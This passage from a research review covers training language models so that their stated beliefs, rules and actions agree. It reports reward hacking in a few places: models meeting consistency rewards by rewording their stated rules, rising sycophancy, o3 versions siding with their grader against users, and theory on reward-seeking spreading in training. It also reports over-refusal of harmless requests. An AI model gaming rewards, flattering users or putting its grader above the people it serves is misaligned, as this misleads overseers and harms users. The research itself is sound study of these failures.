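De Finetti's theorem covers only beliefs. Andrews proposes a similar test for preferences, based on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. The tester gives the model a budget and a list of prices, records what it buys, and repeats this with other prices. If the model buys tea when it could have afforded coffee, it has shown a preference for tea. If it later buys coffee when tea would have been cheaper, the two choices contradict each other. Afriat proved that a set of purchases fits some utility function if and only if no chain of such comparisons leads to a contradiction.

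A model can pass both tests without its beliefs guiding its purchases. Suppose it assigns a 50% chance to a student leaving and a 50% chance to the student staying, then buys tickets that pay 1 on each outcome.

| | Price of "leaves" | Price of "stays" | Budget | "Leaves" bought | "Stays" bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 20 | 24 | 14 |
| Round 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 100 | 70 | 120 |

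The probabilities are coherent. The purchases also pass Afriat's test, because the second set of tickets would have cost 90 at the first round's prices, more than the budget of 20. But no single belief explains both rounds for a buyer who isn't risk-seeking. Such a buyer values an extra dollar no more in an outcome that already pays more, so they would hold more "leaves" than "stays" tickets only if their odds of the student leaving were at least the ratio of the "leaves" price to the "stays" price. In round 1 that ratio is 0.60/0.40, so the model's purchases require it to believe the student has at least a 60% chance of leaving. In round 2 it holds more "stays" tickets, which requires a belief of at most 40%.

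*Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives a condition that covers any number of rounds and outcomes. It applies to any list of paired purchases that meets two requirements. In each pair, the model bought more of the first ticket than of the second. Across the list, each outcome and each round appears in first place as often as in second place. For any such list, dividing the first ticket's price by the second's in each pair and multiplying the results must give a product no greater than 1. Because the list is balanced, the unknown probabilities cancel out, and so does the unknown value of extra money in each round. In the example, the product is (0.60/0.40) × (0.60/0.40) = 2.25.

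Echenique and Saito proved that purchases meet this condition if and only if one belief and one utility function that isn't risk-seeking could explain them all. The survey *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) contains another example of choices that pass a basic preference test but that no such belief and utility function could explain.

Andrews turns the condition into a penalty by ignoring pairs with similar quantities until the remaining pairs satisfy it. In the example, the smaller quantity is 58% of the larger in both rounds, so Andrews has to ignore every pair at least that close, which gives a penalty of 1 − 0.58 = 0.42.

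This test infers the model's belief from its purchases and never compares it with the belief the model states, so it still doesn't test belief-action consistency. A model whose purchases all fit a belief of 60% would pass even if it answered "20%" when asked. The same reasoning about prices could be used to check the stated belief. If the model states a 20% chance of "leaves", the odds are 0.25, so a buyer who isn't risk-seeking should hold more "leaves" than "stays" tickets only when "leaves" costs at most a quarter as much. Echenique and Saito also have a version for outcomes with known probabilities, and a researcher could replace those with the model's stated probabilities.

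The test may also be too strict. A university that needed money more when students left could reasonably make the purchases in the table. Andrews notes that some people would want a model to be wary of bets with unknown odds, and the condition rules out that wariness. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had applied the condition to a language model, even as a measurement.

Training on the preference half has gone slightly further, though not with a language model. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) fine-tuned Chronos-2, which forecasts numerical series, on artificial purchases that satisfied Afriat's condition. Its errors in predicting real people's purchases fell by 17% to 31%, depending on how far ahead it predicted. Aguiar and Kashaev chose artificial data over Andrews's penalty partly because a penalty requires choosing a weight and could disrupt training in unexpected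 ways.

### Training against a bettor

The forecasting experiment by Chandak and colleagues slightly reduced contradictions, although it was not designed to. Other researchers have trained language models specifically for coherence. Andrews's review includes self-training on artificial text, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses the bettor's profit as the training signal.

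The paper first explains why pre-training can produce contradictions. Suppose half of the training texts assert a claim and half deny it, and that 80% of the texts asserting it are formal, compared with 20% of those denying it. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will support the claim with 80% probability after a formal question and 20% after a casual one. A bettor who sells half a ticket at 0.80 and buys half at 0.20 makes 0.30 whether or not the claim is true. Although style is evidence about who wrote a text, the style of a user's question is not evidence about whether the claim is true. More text of the same kind would not fix this, because the training objective never compares the two answers.

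Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, to judge facts as true or false. Some runs added a penalty equal to the profit from two kinds of bet: a statement against its negation, and the same statement in two question formats. Each bet involves only two answers, so the penalty is easy to compute but can miss some contradictions. The penalty is a smooth function of the probabilities that the model gives to its first answer token, so training can reduce it directly, without reinforcement learning. This means it shapes the model's token probabilities rather than the probabilities it states in its answers.

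| Training | Profit from negations | Profit across formats | Facts judged correctly | Chains of inference answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.099 | 55% | 72% |
| Facts only (4 runs) | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and betting penalty (4 runs) | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts only, second experiment (10 runs) | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts, weaker betting penalty and Brier penalty (10 runs) | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

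In the first experiment, the betting penalty nearly eliminated contradictions between statements and their negations, but in half of the runs the model's probabilities no longer reflected which statements were true. In some of these runs it assigned 50% to everything, and in others it assigned extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but not with the facts. The second experiment added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known, and kept the version with the best validation score from each run. Accuracy then stayed close to that of ordinary training, and eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability.

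In a further test, the Brier penalty alone cut the profit from negations to 0.118, so it accounts for some of that improvement. It did not reduce contradictions between question formats, where the whole gain came from the betting penalty.

Under a theorem that Dragonevskiy extends, moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured by squared distance, improves the total Brier score in every possible outcome. The failures in the first experiment don't contradict this, because training can stop at any coherent pair, not just the nearest. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a student leaves and 50% that the student stays. The nearest coherent pair is 55% and 45%. Moving there lowers the total score from 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.410 to 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 if the student leaves, and from 0.610 to 0.605 if the student stays. But 100% and 0% are also coherent, and their total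 score is 2 if the student stays.

Even the nearest coherent answers can be worse than the originals by another measure, the share on the correct side of 50%. Dragonevskiy applied this correction to the untrained model's answers. That share rose from 53% to 61% when the correction made answers to statements and their negations coherent, but fell from 50% to 47% when it made answers in two formats agree.

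Larger models were harder to assess. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B had almost no contradictions within a single question format, but nearly all its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. A model that always gives extreme probabilities can pass many checks even if those probabilities are unjustified. With the settings from the second experiment, one of four training runs at this size fell to 51% accuracy on facts. Four exploratory runs with a weaker betting penalty or a stronger Brier penalty did not collapse this way.

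### Matching descriptions to behaviour

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour to agree. The method starts with pairs of prompts. One prompt asks the model to do something, such as respond to a user's request, and the other asks how it handles requests of that kind. The model answers each without seeing its answer to the other, so it can't make up a description to fit what it has just done.

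A score φ then measures how well the description predicts the behaviour. Training follows the average of

φ × [∇ log π(behaviour | request) + ∇ log π(description | question)]

where π is the model's probability of an output and ∇ is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the term after it fastest. When a pair gets a high score, this update makes both outputs more likely. In practice, the researchers use a version of GRPO with eight or ten candidates for each output, and score each candidate against a single reference output from the other side.

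They also weight the behaviour term by λ and the description term by 1 − λ, which controls how much each one changes. With λ = 0, only the description changes, and with λ = 1, only the behaviour does. This choice would matter for beliefs and actions. Suppose a model gives a student a 20% chance of leaving but withholds support, even though the threshold for offering it is 9.1%. If training changed the action, the model would offer support. If training changed the report, the model might lower its stated probability to 5%, which would also make the two agree, but the student still wouldn't get help.

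The first experiment used 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. Supervised fine-tuning taught Llama 3.1 8B to imitate flips of every coin. For 50 coins, it also taught the model to report the chance of heads. Pres and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train only the reports for 40 of the remaining coins, keeping the last ten for testing. If the model produced h heads and t tails and reported a probability p, its score was

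[h × log p + t × log(1 − p)] / (h + t)

This is the log score from *Rewarding Doubt*, with the model's own flips as the outcomes, so it is highest when p equals the share of heads.

On the ten test coins, R² between the reported probabilities and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 is no better than giving the average for every coin. A model trained on the true probabilities of the 40 coins reached 0.62, so training on the model's own behaviour taught it to describe unfamiliar coins about as well as training on the right answers did. The result is clear, but it rests on ten coins and one training run.

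It also concerns whether a model's samples match the probabilities it reports, rather than whether its decisions follow from its beliefs. A model that reports a 20% chance of heads should produce heads about 20% of the time, but a model that gives a student a 20% chance of leaving should offer support every time if the threshold for offering it is 9.1%. To train belief-action consistency, φ would have to check the action against the threshold.

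In the second experiment, the behaviour was how the model responded to sensitive requests, and the description was a two- or three-sentence rule stating what it would refuse. The same model judged whether each response followed the rule, acting as a jury under eight different prompts. Training used 756 requests.

When only the descriptions changed, they matched the model's behaviour much more closely. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as an auditor. It read each rule and wrote new requests that the model would refuse if it followed the rule. The model refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% afterwards. It answered 99% of the requests that its rules allowed. The auditor also predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests written without reference to the rules. Reported figures imply that its predictions were 73% accurate without the rules, about 71% accurate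 with the untrained model's rules, and about 95% accurate with the trained model's rules.

When training changed only the model's behaviour, its failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%, a substantial drawback for users. The auditor's success with requests that the model should refuse rose only to 62%, and a comparison model trained to give responses it would endorse, without reference to any stated rule, did slightly better. The safety gain may therefore come more from general training on the model's own judgments than from consistency with its rules. Training both the rules and the behaviour gave results in between, with 91% on the auditor's test and a HarmBench failure rate of 3.5%.

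### Agreement without better beliefs

The main objection to all these rewards is that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate or behaving better. The table shows an easy way to satisfy each reward and what the researchers do to prevent it.

| Reward or penalty | Used in training? | An easy way to satisfy it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from the best Dutch book (Andrews; Andrews and Sarkar) | Only proposed | Give the same coherent probabilities in every case | Other rewards and tests |
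| Afriat's preference test (Andrews) | Proposed as a penalty; artificial data used with a numerical forecaster | Follow any fixed preference, good or bad | Other rewards and tests |
| One belief behind all purchases (Andrews) | Only proposed | Buy equal numbers of every ticket | Other rewards and tests |
| Profit from two-answer bets (Dragonevskiy) | Yes, by direct optimisation | Give 50% to everything, or be certain without grounds | Brier penalty on known facts |
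| Match between reports and coin flips (Pres and colleagues) | Yes, by reinforcement learning | Always flip heads and report 100% | Train only the reports; penalise changes in the flips |
| Match between rules and responses (Pres and colleagues) | Yes, by reinforcement learning | Promise to "be safe", or refuse everything | Specific questions, a varied jury, a penalty for needless refusals |

A reward for belief-action consistency would have the same weakness. If it checked only whether the model's action followed from its stated belief and the supplied utilities, the model could earn the full reward by giving every student a 0% chance of leaving and never offering support. Varying the utilities wouldn't help, because 0% is below every positive threshold for offering support.

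Adding a proper scoring rule would rule out this solution, but training would again require known outcomes. Dragonevskiy's experiments suggest that not every question needs one. The Brier penalty applied only to facts with known answers, while the betting penalty also covered statements about invented people and things. With consistency rewards, a limited set of known outcomes could be enough to train a model on many related questions, although these experiments don't show how small that set could be.

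Vague statements are harder to exclude than uninformative probabilities, because no formula measures how much a sentence commits a model to. In early versions of Self-CTRL, models often described every kind of behaviour with the same principle, "be safe". Pres and colleagues responded by asking for specific criteria and using jurors with opposing ethical views, who were less likely to agree that a response followed a vague rule. Qwen3 8B's descriptions improved little, though. The model refused so few requests that a vague rule fitted its behaviour as well as a precise one. The training requests therefore have to include some the model will refuse and some it will answer.

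One published example shows how a changed report can produce agreement. A user asks the model to search university applicants' statements for signs of poor "cultural fit", particularly among minority applicants. The untrained model states a rule that forbids discriminatory content but agrees to help, and the jury scores the rule and response 0. After training on descriptions alone, the model still agrees to help. Its rule now forbids only extreme material, such as instructions for suicide or making explosives, and the score is 1. The new rule describes the model's behavior more accurately, but the applicants are no better off. The jury accepted this rule even though its instructions were to reject rules irrelevant to the request.

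Consistency training can also make a model give the wrong answer more often. Pres and colleagues mention in their position paper that it increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in models built to study the problem. If a model has one sound answer and one that flatters the user, it can earn a reward for making them match by settling on either.

In decision tasks, a developer can train the model to keep the belief it stated before seeing any costs, as Yamin and colleagues did with supervised fine-tuning. The model then can't revise that belief to make a bad decision look consistent, though any error in the original belief still affects the action.

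## Whether the trained behaviour carries over to new tasks

A model that learns to offer support to struggling students may have learned a general habit of deciding, or only what to do about struggling students. A model with the general habit combines the probability it has reached with the losses given in the prompt, and chooses the action they imply. The narrower kind of learning is a patch, a response that depends on some feature of the training prompts, such as a particular word, a format or the usual size of the numbers. A test that changes this feature should give different results for a patch than for a general habit.

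Such tests form a ladder, from small changes to large ones.

| What is new | Example | A patch that would fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Another student at the same university | Remembering the right action for particular records |
| Domain | A machine that may break down | Acting when someone has failed many courses |
| Framing | Insurance against a dropout, after training on interventions | Reacting to the word "intervene" |
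| Payoff structure | A certain fee, or a larger one paid only if the student leaves | Taking the certain option whenever the event is likely |
| Richer choices | Three kinds of support at different prices | Comparing the probability with a single cut-off |
| Long tasks | Paying for an interview with the student before deciding | Comparing only the costs of the current step |

A test is informative only if it changes the right feature. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. Testing it on a thousand new levels with the coin in the same place would not have exposed the mistake. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that salient features drove how agents generalised,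 based on more than 100 training sequences and 250 unfamiliar environments. In a decision prompt, the most salient feature may well be the largest number.

### Training on the model's own belief

The training study by Yamin and colleagues covers the first four rungs of the ladder. It used only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The researchers turned rows from 20 public datasets into short written cases about subjects such as loans, hospital readmissions, spam and faulty steel plates. They took ten cases from each dataset and posed each case twice for every combination of five cost pairs and eight framings, which gave 16,000 decision prompts. The cost pairs set the decision threshold at 9.1%, 16.7%, 50%, 83.3% or 90.9%, but the threshold does not appear in any prompt.

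The eight framings belong to four classes. At a threshold of 9.1%, the student's case would read roughly as follows.

| Class | Framings | The choice |
|---|---|---|
| Protective action | Intervention; insurance | Pay 100 to avoid a loss of 1,100 if the student leaves |
| Bet or contract | Betting; trading | Risk 100 to make a profit of 1,000 if the student leaves |
| Certain or conditional payment | Flat fee or contingency fee; cashing out or holding out | Take 100 now, or 1,100 only if the student leaves |
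| Abstract ratio | Costs of errors; rewards for correct actions | A miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, or spotting a dropout earns ten times as much as spotting a stayer |

The insurance and contingency-fee framings pose the same decision, but when a dropout is likely, the right choice is the certain payment in the insurance framing and the uncertain one in the contingency framing. A model that had only learned to play safe by taking the certain payment when the event looks likely would do well on insurance and badly on contingency fees.

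The researchers trained six small open models, three versions of Gemma 4 with between 5 and 12 billion parameters and three of Qwen3.5 with 2, 4 and 9 billion. The example answers did not use the dataset's record of what really happened. If the untrained model gave a student a 4% chance of leaving, the example answer at a threshold of 9.1% was to state 4% and not act, even if that student did leave. This trains the model to act on its beliefs without training it to change them.

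The example answers came in two versions, one with only the probability and the action and the other with a chain of thought. To make the chain of thought, the researchers took part of the model's own earlier reasoning about the case, set its final probability to the average of the five elicited beliefs, and added a calculation generated by a formula from the payoffs in the prompt.

The researchers trained the models on fifteen datasets and kept the other five for testing. Each training run also left out two of the eight framings. In half of the runs, these two made up a whole class, such as betting and trading. In the other half, they came from different classes, so a model tested on betting had already seen trading.

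### New subjects were easier than new payoffs

Before training, when the models were told to answer directly without showing any reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it gave in the same reply. The upper end of that range is no better than chance. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

Training on direct answers reduced these contradictions for every model in every part of the test. On the five unfamiliar datasets, five of the six models had error rates within 3 percentage points of their rates on the familiar ones, and the sixth did slightly better on the unfamiliar ones. What the models learned carried over to subjects they had never practised on, so it is unlikely to have been a correction specific to details such as failed courses or late payments.

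Every model made more errors on a framing missing from its training. Errors rose further when the whole class of framings was missing, to between 16% and 43%. Even then, each trained model did better than its untrained version given the same direct prompt. The behaviour learned through direct training therefore depends very little on the subject of the decision, but a good deal on how the prompt lays out the payoffs.

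Chain-of-thought training gave lower error rates than direct training in every comparison except one. Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of decisions when the framing was familiar. A fair comparison also includes the same models prompted to think first, without training. Under that condition, these three contradicted their stated beliefs in only 5% to 8% of decisions. The three weaker models still did so in 15% to 50% of decisions, with or without worked examples in the prompt, and training cut their error rates several-fold.

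Three models (Gemma E4B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B) did worse on an entirely new class of payoffs after chain-of-thought training than with the reasoning prompt alone. Yamin and colleagues conclude that recognising a new payoff structure is the skill these models learn least well. A plausible reason is that the model learns the worked calculation as a template. Suppose it has trained mostly on insurance problems, where the certain amount is a cost, and then has to choose between a flat fee of 100 and a contingency fee of 1,100. At a 5% chance of dropout, the contingency fee is worth 55 on average, so the flat fee is better. A model that enters the 100 with a minus sign will compare −100 with 55 and take the gamble. An untrained model would have no such template and would have to determine from the offer whether the 100 is a gain or a cost. The study doesn't break down the errors in a way that would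 confirm this explanation.

### Keeping the belief fixed

Belief distortion followed the opposite pattern. To measure it, the researchers compared the belief each model stated alongside its decision with the average of its five earlier answers. They then allowed for ordinary variation between runs. If σ_C is the spread of the beliefs stated with a decision and σ_A the spread of a single earlier answer, the average gap that noise alone produces is about

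floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

and the excess distortion is

√(gap² − floor²)

with a minimum of zero. If both spreads are 10 percentage points, the floor is 8.7 points, and an observed gap of 20 points counts as an excess of 18.

Without training, mentioning payoffs moved the models' beliefs by 16 to 24 points more than noise when they answered directly, and by 10 to 27 points more when they reasoned first. After direct training, mentioning payoffs moved them by 2 to 12 points more than noise.

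| | On unfamiliar datasets | On unfamiliar framings |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing against the stated belief | Little change | More errors in every model |
| Shifting the belief when costs appear | Two to three times as much | At most 2 points more |

The pattern makes sense if the models separately learned to ignore payoffs when estimating a probability and to give particular answers in familiar domains. Ignoring payoffs is the same task however they are presented, so a new framing does little harm. But the estimates depend on the subject, such as students or steel plates, and some of their stability in a familiar domain may come from memory of similar cases in training. Only the unfamiliar datasets show how stable the model's beliefs are without that practice, and there the models still improve, but by less.

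Chain-of-thought training was less dependable here. It helped the four smaller models, but the beliefs of Gemma 12B and Qwen 9B were about as steady with the reasoning prompt alone as with training. In several parts of the test, the trained versions were no better or slightly worse.

### Noticing that a cost is missing

A model that has learned the decision rule in general should also detect when the rule can't be applied. If the prompt gives the loss from a missed dropout but not the loss from unneeded support, the threshold can't be calculated, and no belief about the chance of dropout justifies either action. A model that has only learned to react to large numbers would act anyway.

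Yamin and colleagues removed the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a miss, or both from half of their prompts. They replaced each one with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about how many minutes the intervention takes. The model had to give its probability, say which costs were missing, and make a decision only if none were missing.

Untrained models answering directly were correct in 11% to 43% of cases. Always replying that nothing is missing would be correct half the time, so the models were failing on some complete problems as well as incomplete ones. Prompting the larger models to reason, or giving them worked examples, raised their accuracy to at most 87%. The researchers then trained new versions of the models on this task.

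| | Identified what was missing | Chose against own belief when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 85% to 99.7% | 12% to 27% |
| Chain-of-thought training | 59% to 93% | 9% to 50% |
| Direct model for the check, separate chain-of-thought model for the decision | Same as direct training | 2% to 18% |

The combination in the last row passes a problem to the second model only if the first finds nothing missing. It gave the highest share of fully correct answers for five of the six models, 88% to 99%. Training one model to do both jobs made its decisions worse, although the decision problems were no harder. This is evidence against the model having learned a robust general habit, since a person who understood the threshold rule would not usually get worse at applying it when they also had to check for missing figures.

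Models this small matter in practice because hospitals and banks sometimes have to run a model on their own machines. But the training study covers only a simple setting, with two actions and two costs, where the strongest models already act close to the stated threshold. The higher rungs of the ladder, which the study does not cover, are of more interest for those models.

### Would reinforcement learning transfer better?

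The best-known evidence that trained behaviour would carry over to new tasks comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025). They took an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that had already had some supervised fine-tuning, then trained it further with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. One task was a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. The second task was street navigation, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning.

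A later reply by Lin and colleagues (2025), *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attributes much of this collapse to training prompts that never varied. When the instructions are always the same, a model can learn to produce the right answers without using them. When the researchers varied the instructions and included worked reasoning in the example answers, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the card game and on a box-pushing puzzle.

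The training study by Yamin and colleagues had both of those features. Every run used six framings and fifteen subjects, and one version included worked calculations. The models' good transfer to new subjects is consistent with the reply, but their errors on new classes of payoffs suggest that varied prompts help models generalise mainly across the features that were varied. Training on fifteen subjects encouraged the models to ignore the subject, whereas three classes of payoff may be too few to teach them that payoffs can take any form.

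Reinforcement learning has this problem too. Chandak and colleagues' forecasting model, trained with rewards on open-ended questions, did not improve on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. But when Chen and colleagues moved their bandit agents to negative payoffs, the agent trained by reinforcement learning to match the UCB rule performed better than the one trained to imitate UCB's calculations. Self-CTRL's reinforcement learning also carried over to unfamiliar coins and requests. None of these comparisons measures whether a choice under stated costs follows from a stated probability, so they only suggest how a reinforcement learning version of the training study might turn out. The advantage Chu and colleagues found is probably larger than one should expect when the supervised examples are varied and well designed.

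A reinforcement learning version would also teach something different, depending on the reward. Suppose 20% of a group of students leave, but the model puts the figure at 4%. With a threshold of 9.1%, the example answer in supervised training is to withhold support, because 4% is below the threshold. If the reward is the money saved, it favours offering support, which costs 80 on average for these students, while withholding it costs 200. Unless something moves the model's stated belief above 9.1%, the model earns more reward by acting against that belief. A developer could add a proper scoring rule to correct the belief, or reward the model for matching its action to its belief while holding the belief fixed. All of these count as "reinforcement learning on decision tasks", but each would produce a different model. To compare any of them fairly with supervised fine-tuning, researchers would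 have to elicit beliefs and record actions before and after training, on subjects and payoff classes that both methods left out.

### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

The choice of example answers can matter as much as the choice between imitation and reward. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recommend flights over five rounds. In each round the model sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. It then learns which flight the user preferred. The user has a fixed weight for each of the four features, chosen from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so there are 5⁴ = 625 possible users. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with a probability for each, updates it after every choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility,

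EU(flight) = Σ P(weights) × (features of the flight · weights)

where the sum runs over the possible users.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model to imitate the users' true choices and another to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, tested both copies again, using Gemma 2 9B. The copy trained on recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, and the copy trained on true choices 69%. The untrained model's agreement was close to the one-third expected from guessing.

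Measuring agreement with the Bayesian assistant favours the model trained to imitate it. But there is a good reason to expect users' true choices to be worse training data than the assistant's recommendations. In the first round the model knows nothing about the user, and the "right" answer may be a cheap flight for one user and an early one for the next. Imitating those answers trains the model to commit to guesses that the evidence can't support, whereas the assistant's recommendations depend only on what the model could have known. This is also a reason to build example answers from a model's belief, as in the student case, rather than from what the student later did.

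When the model trained on the assistant's recommendations chose wrongly, it gave the second-best flight an average probability of 52% and the worst flight 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. Reordering the earlier rounds or replacing one of the user's choices with a random one made no significant difference to either model. Replacing three choices with random ones made both models agree less with the assistant.

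Qiu and colleagues report that the skill also carried over from flights to hotels and web shopping. These tasks involve three options and several rounds, so the skill transferred across domains in a more complex setting than yes-or-no decisions. But they all require the model to work out what somebody likes and recommend something. The model never states a belief about the user, so its recommendations can't contradict a stated belief, and Tsvilodub and colleagues had to look for its beliefs inside the network.

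In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a language model again imitates a Bayesian teacher, but this time it writes down its beliefs. The tasks are recommending films, working out a hidden circuit and guessing words. Before recommending a film, the model writes its estimate of the user's preference weights and the value of each candidate under those weights, then recommends the candidate with the highest value, so a reader can check every step. This is a natural way to extend belief-action consistency to choices among many options, where no single threshold exists. However, the answer format builds in that consistency, so a new task that did not ask the model to list these values would be a stricter test of whether the behaviour carries over.

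For long tasks, the evidence comes mostly from the bandit and information-gathering experiments. Higher scores carried over to new tasks in these experiments, but nobody measured whether the agents' beliefs guided their choices.

### Narrow imitation with broad effects

Supervised fine-tuning can also change far more than its examples cover. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They wrote six sets of about 343 replies with GPT-4o's help. Each set reflected the belief that one is worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable, but the replies almost never named that belief.

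The researchers then gave each model a questionnaire written by clinicians and counted the reply with the highest probability as the model's choice. Training covered only immediate thoughts, but the questionnaire asked about other things, including how the person copes, what the person remembers and why events happen. On these questions, the share of replies matching the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from an average of 16.7%. Training on neutral replies to the same events did not have this effect. Tone alone does not explain the rise, because among replies of the same tone the models picked the trained belief about half the time, compared with a third by chance.

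One behavioural test bears directly on belief and action. Although no training example contained a factual question, models trained on "incapable" reactions were more likely to answer "I don't know" to such questions than models trained on "capable" ones. Without that option, the two versions answered about the same number of questions correctly. On questions that both could answer, the "incapable" version declined 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the other.

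The training changed a decision without removing the knowledge behind it. It is unclear whether this made the models less consistent, because their confidence also shifted with the positive or negative tone of the training. An "incapable" model might have refused to answer because its estimated chance of being right was lower. Asking the models for a probability and stating a penalty for wrong answers could show whether the training had distorted the belief or raised the threshold for acting on it.

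The trained behaviour carried over only partly. When the researchers gave the models a different role, or none, the shift fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size. Replies that resembled the training text shifted more than others. The researchers also measured each reply's general appeal by replacing the situation with a neutral opening. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting this appeal cut the shift to 6 points and removed its link to the particular belief. Much of what the model had learned was a general preference for certain kinds of reply, regardless of what had happened in the situation.

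Reluctance may have spread so far because it is a disposition, which can affect any answer without a calculation, whereas comparing 80 with 200 requires the model to find the right numbers in an unfamiliar prompt. So imitation can have broad effects, but in decision training this brings risks as well as benefits. If the model intervened in most of the training examples, it could become more inclined to intervene everywhere, and its scores on similar cases would look like success. The training study's five thresholds, which lie symmetrically around 50%, are a sensible precaution against this.

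### Varied tasks and strategies that fit them all

If developers used reinforcement learning, the variety of the tasks would probably matter more than their number. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model's responses. The paper predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

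A simplified calculation, separate from that framework, shows how this could happen. Suppose a patch for each kind of task starts out 1,000 times as likely as one general strategy, and both earn full reward. Let each update on a task multiply the weight of every strategy that works there by 1.01. With 1,000 updates divided equally among N kinds of task, a patch gets 1,000/N of them and the general strategy gets all 1,000, so

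general strategy's weight relative to each patch = 1.01^(1,000 − 1,000/N) / 1,000

With one kind of task, the patch is still a thousand times as likely as the general strategy. With two, it is about seven times as likely. With five, the general strategy is almost three times as likely as each patch, and with ten it is nearly eight times as likely. Real training won't match these figures exactly, because a model rarely tries an unlikely strategy and so gets few chances to reinforce it. Still, the calculation gives a reason to expect that training on twenty kinds of payoff will carry over to new tasks better than training on twenty times as many bets of the same kind.

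A general strategy learned in training may not be the one the developer wanted. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training selects for reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and does that. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough. The diversity needed grows by a roughly constant factor for each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a related, informal argument that a single goal that applies in every context may have an advantage, because widely applicable patterns of thought get reinforced more often.

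Comparing expected costs and working out which action the grader will reward are equally general strategies. If the grader always rewards the action implied by the model's belief and the stated costs, both strategies produce the same choices, even on tasks the model has never seen, so transfer alone can't show which one the model learned. A test that separates them needs a case where the grader rewards a different action from the one the belief and costs imply. Suppose a model gives a student a 20% chance of leaving, the university's costs justify offering support above a 9.1% chance, and the prompt mentions that reviewers will only mark whether the model's action matched what the student did. A model that compares expected costs would offer support because 20% is above the threshold, while a model that seeks the best mark would withhold it because it gives the student an 80% chance of staying.

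Højmark and colleagues made this kind of comparison between versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

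## Whether a trained model acts from the belief it holds inside

Researchers can test a model on a case where two strategies lead to different choices only if they have thought of both strategies. A model that supports students with several failed courses, whatever probability it states, would make nearly the same choices as one that compares its belief with the threshold, because failed courses also make a student more likely to leave. To find out whether the belief causes the action, some researchers look for the belief in the model's internal activity, change it, and see how the model acts.

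### Having information and using it

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in each layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into an answer, such as the probability that a door is open. Without changing the model, researchers fit the probe's weights on examples with known answers, then test the probe on new examples.

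A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Imagine that the activity consisted of only two numbers: h₁, which tracks the chance that a student will leave, and h₂, the number of failed courses. Imagine also that the model offers support when

0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂ > 3

A probe could read the belief perfectly from h₁, and its reading would correlate with the action because students who fail more courses are more likely to leave. But changing h₁ would never change the decision. Researchers can test whether a belief affects the action with a causal intervention, in which they alter some of the model's activations, leave the rest alone and check whether the action changes. They can add a pattern of numbers to the activations, which is called steering, or overwrite them with activations from another run, which is called patching.

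The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives further reasons for caution about probes. A probe can pick up something that merely accompanies the property of interest, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise. Probes can also miss information that the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the parts that represent the objects changed the count, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count well from those parts, but patching them had no effect.

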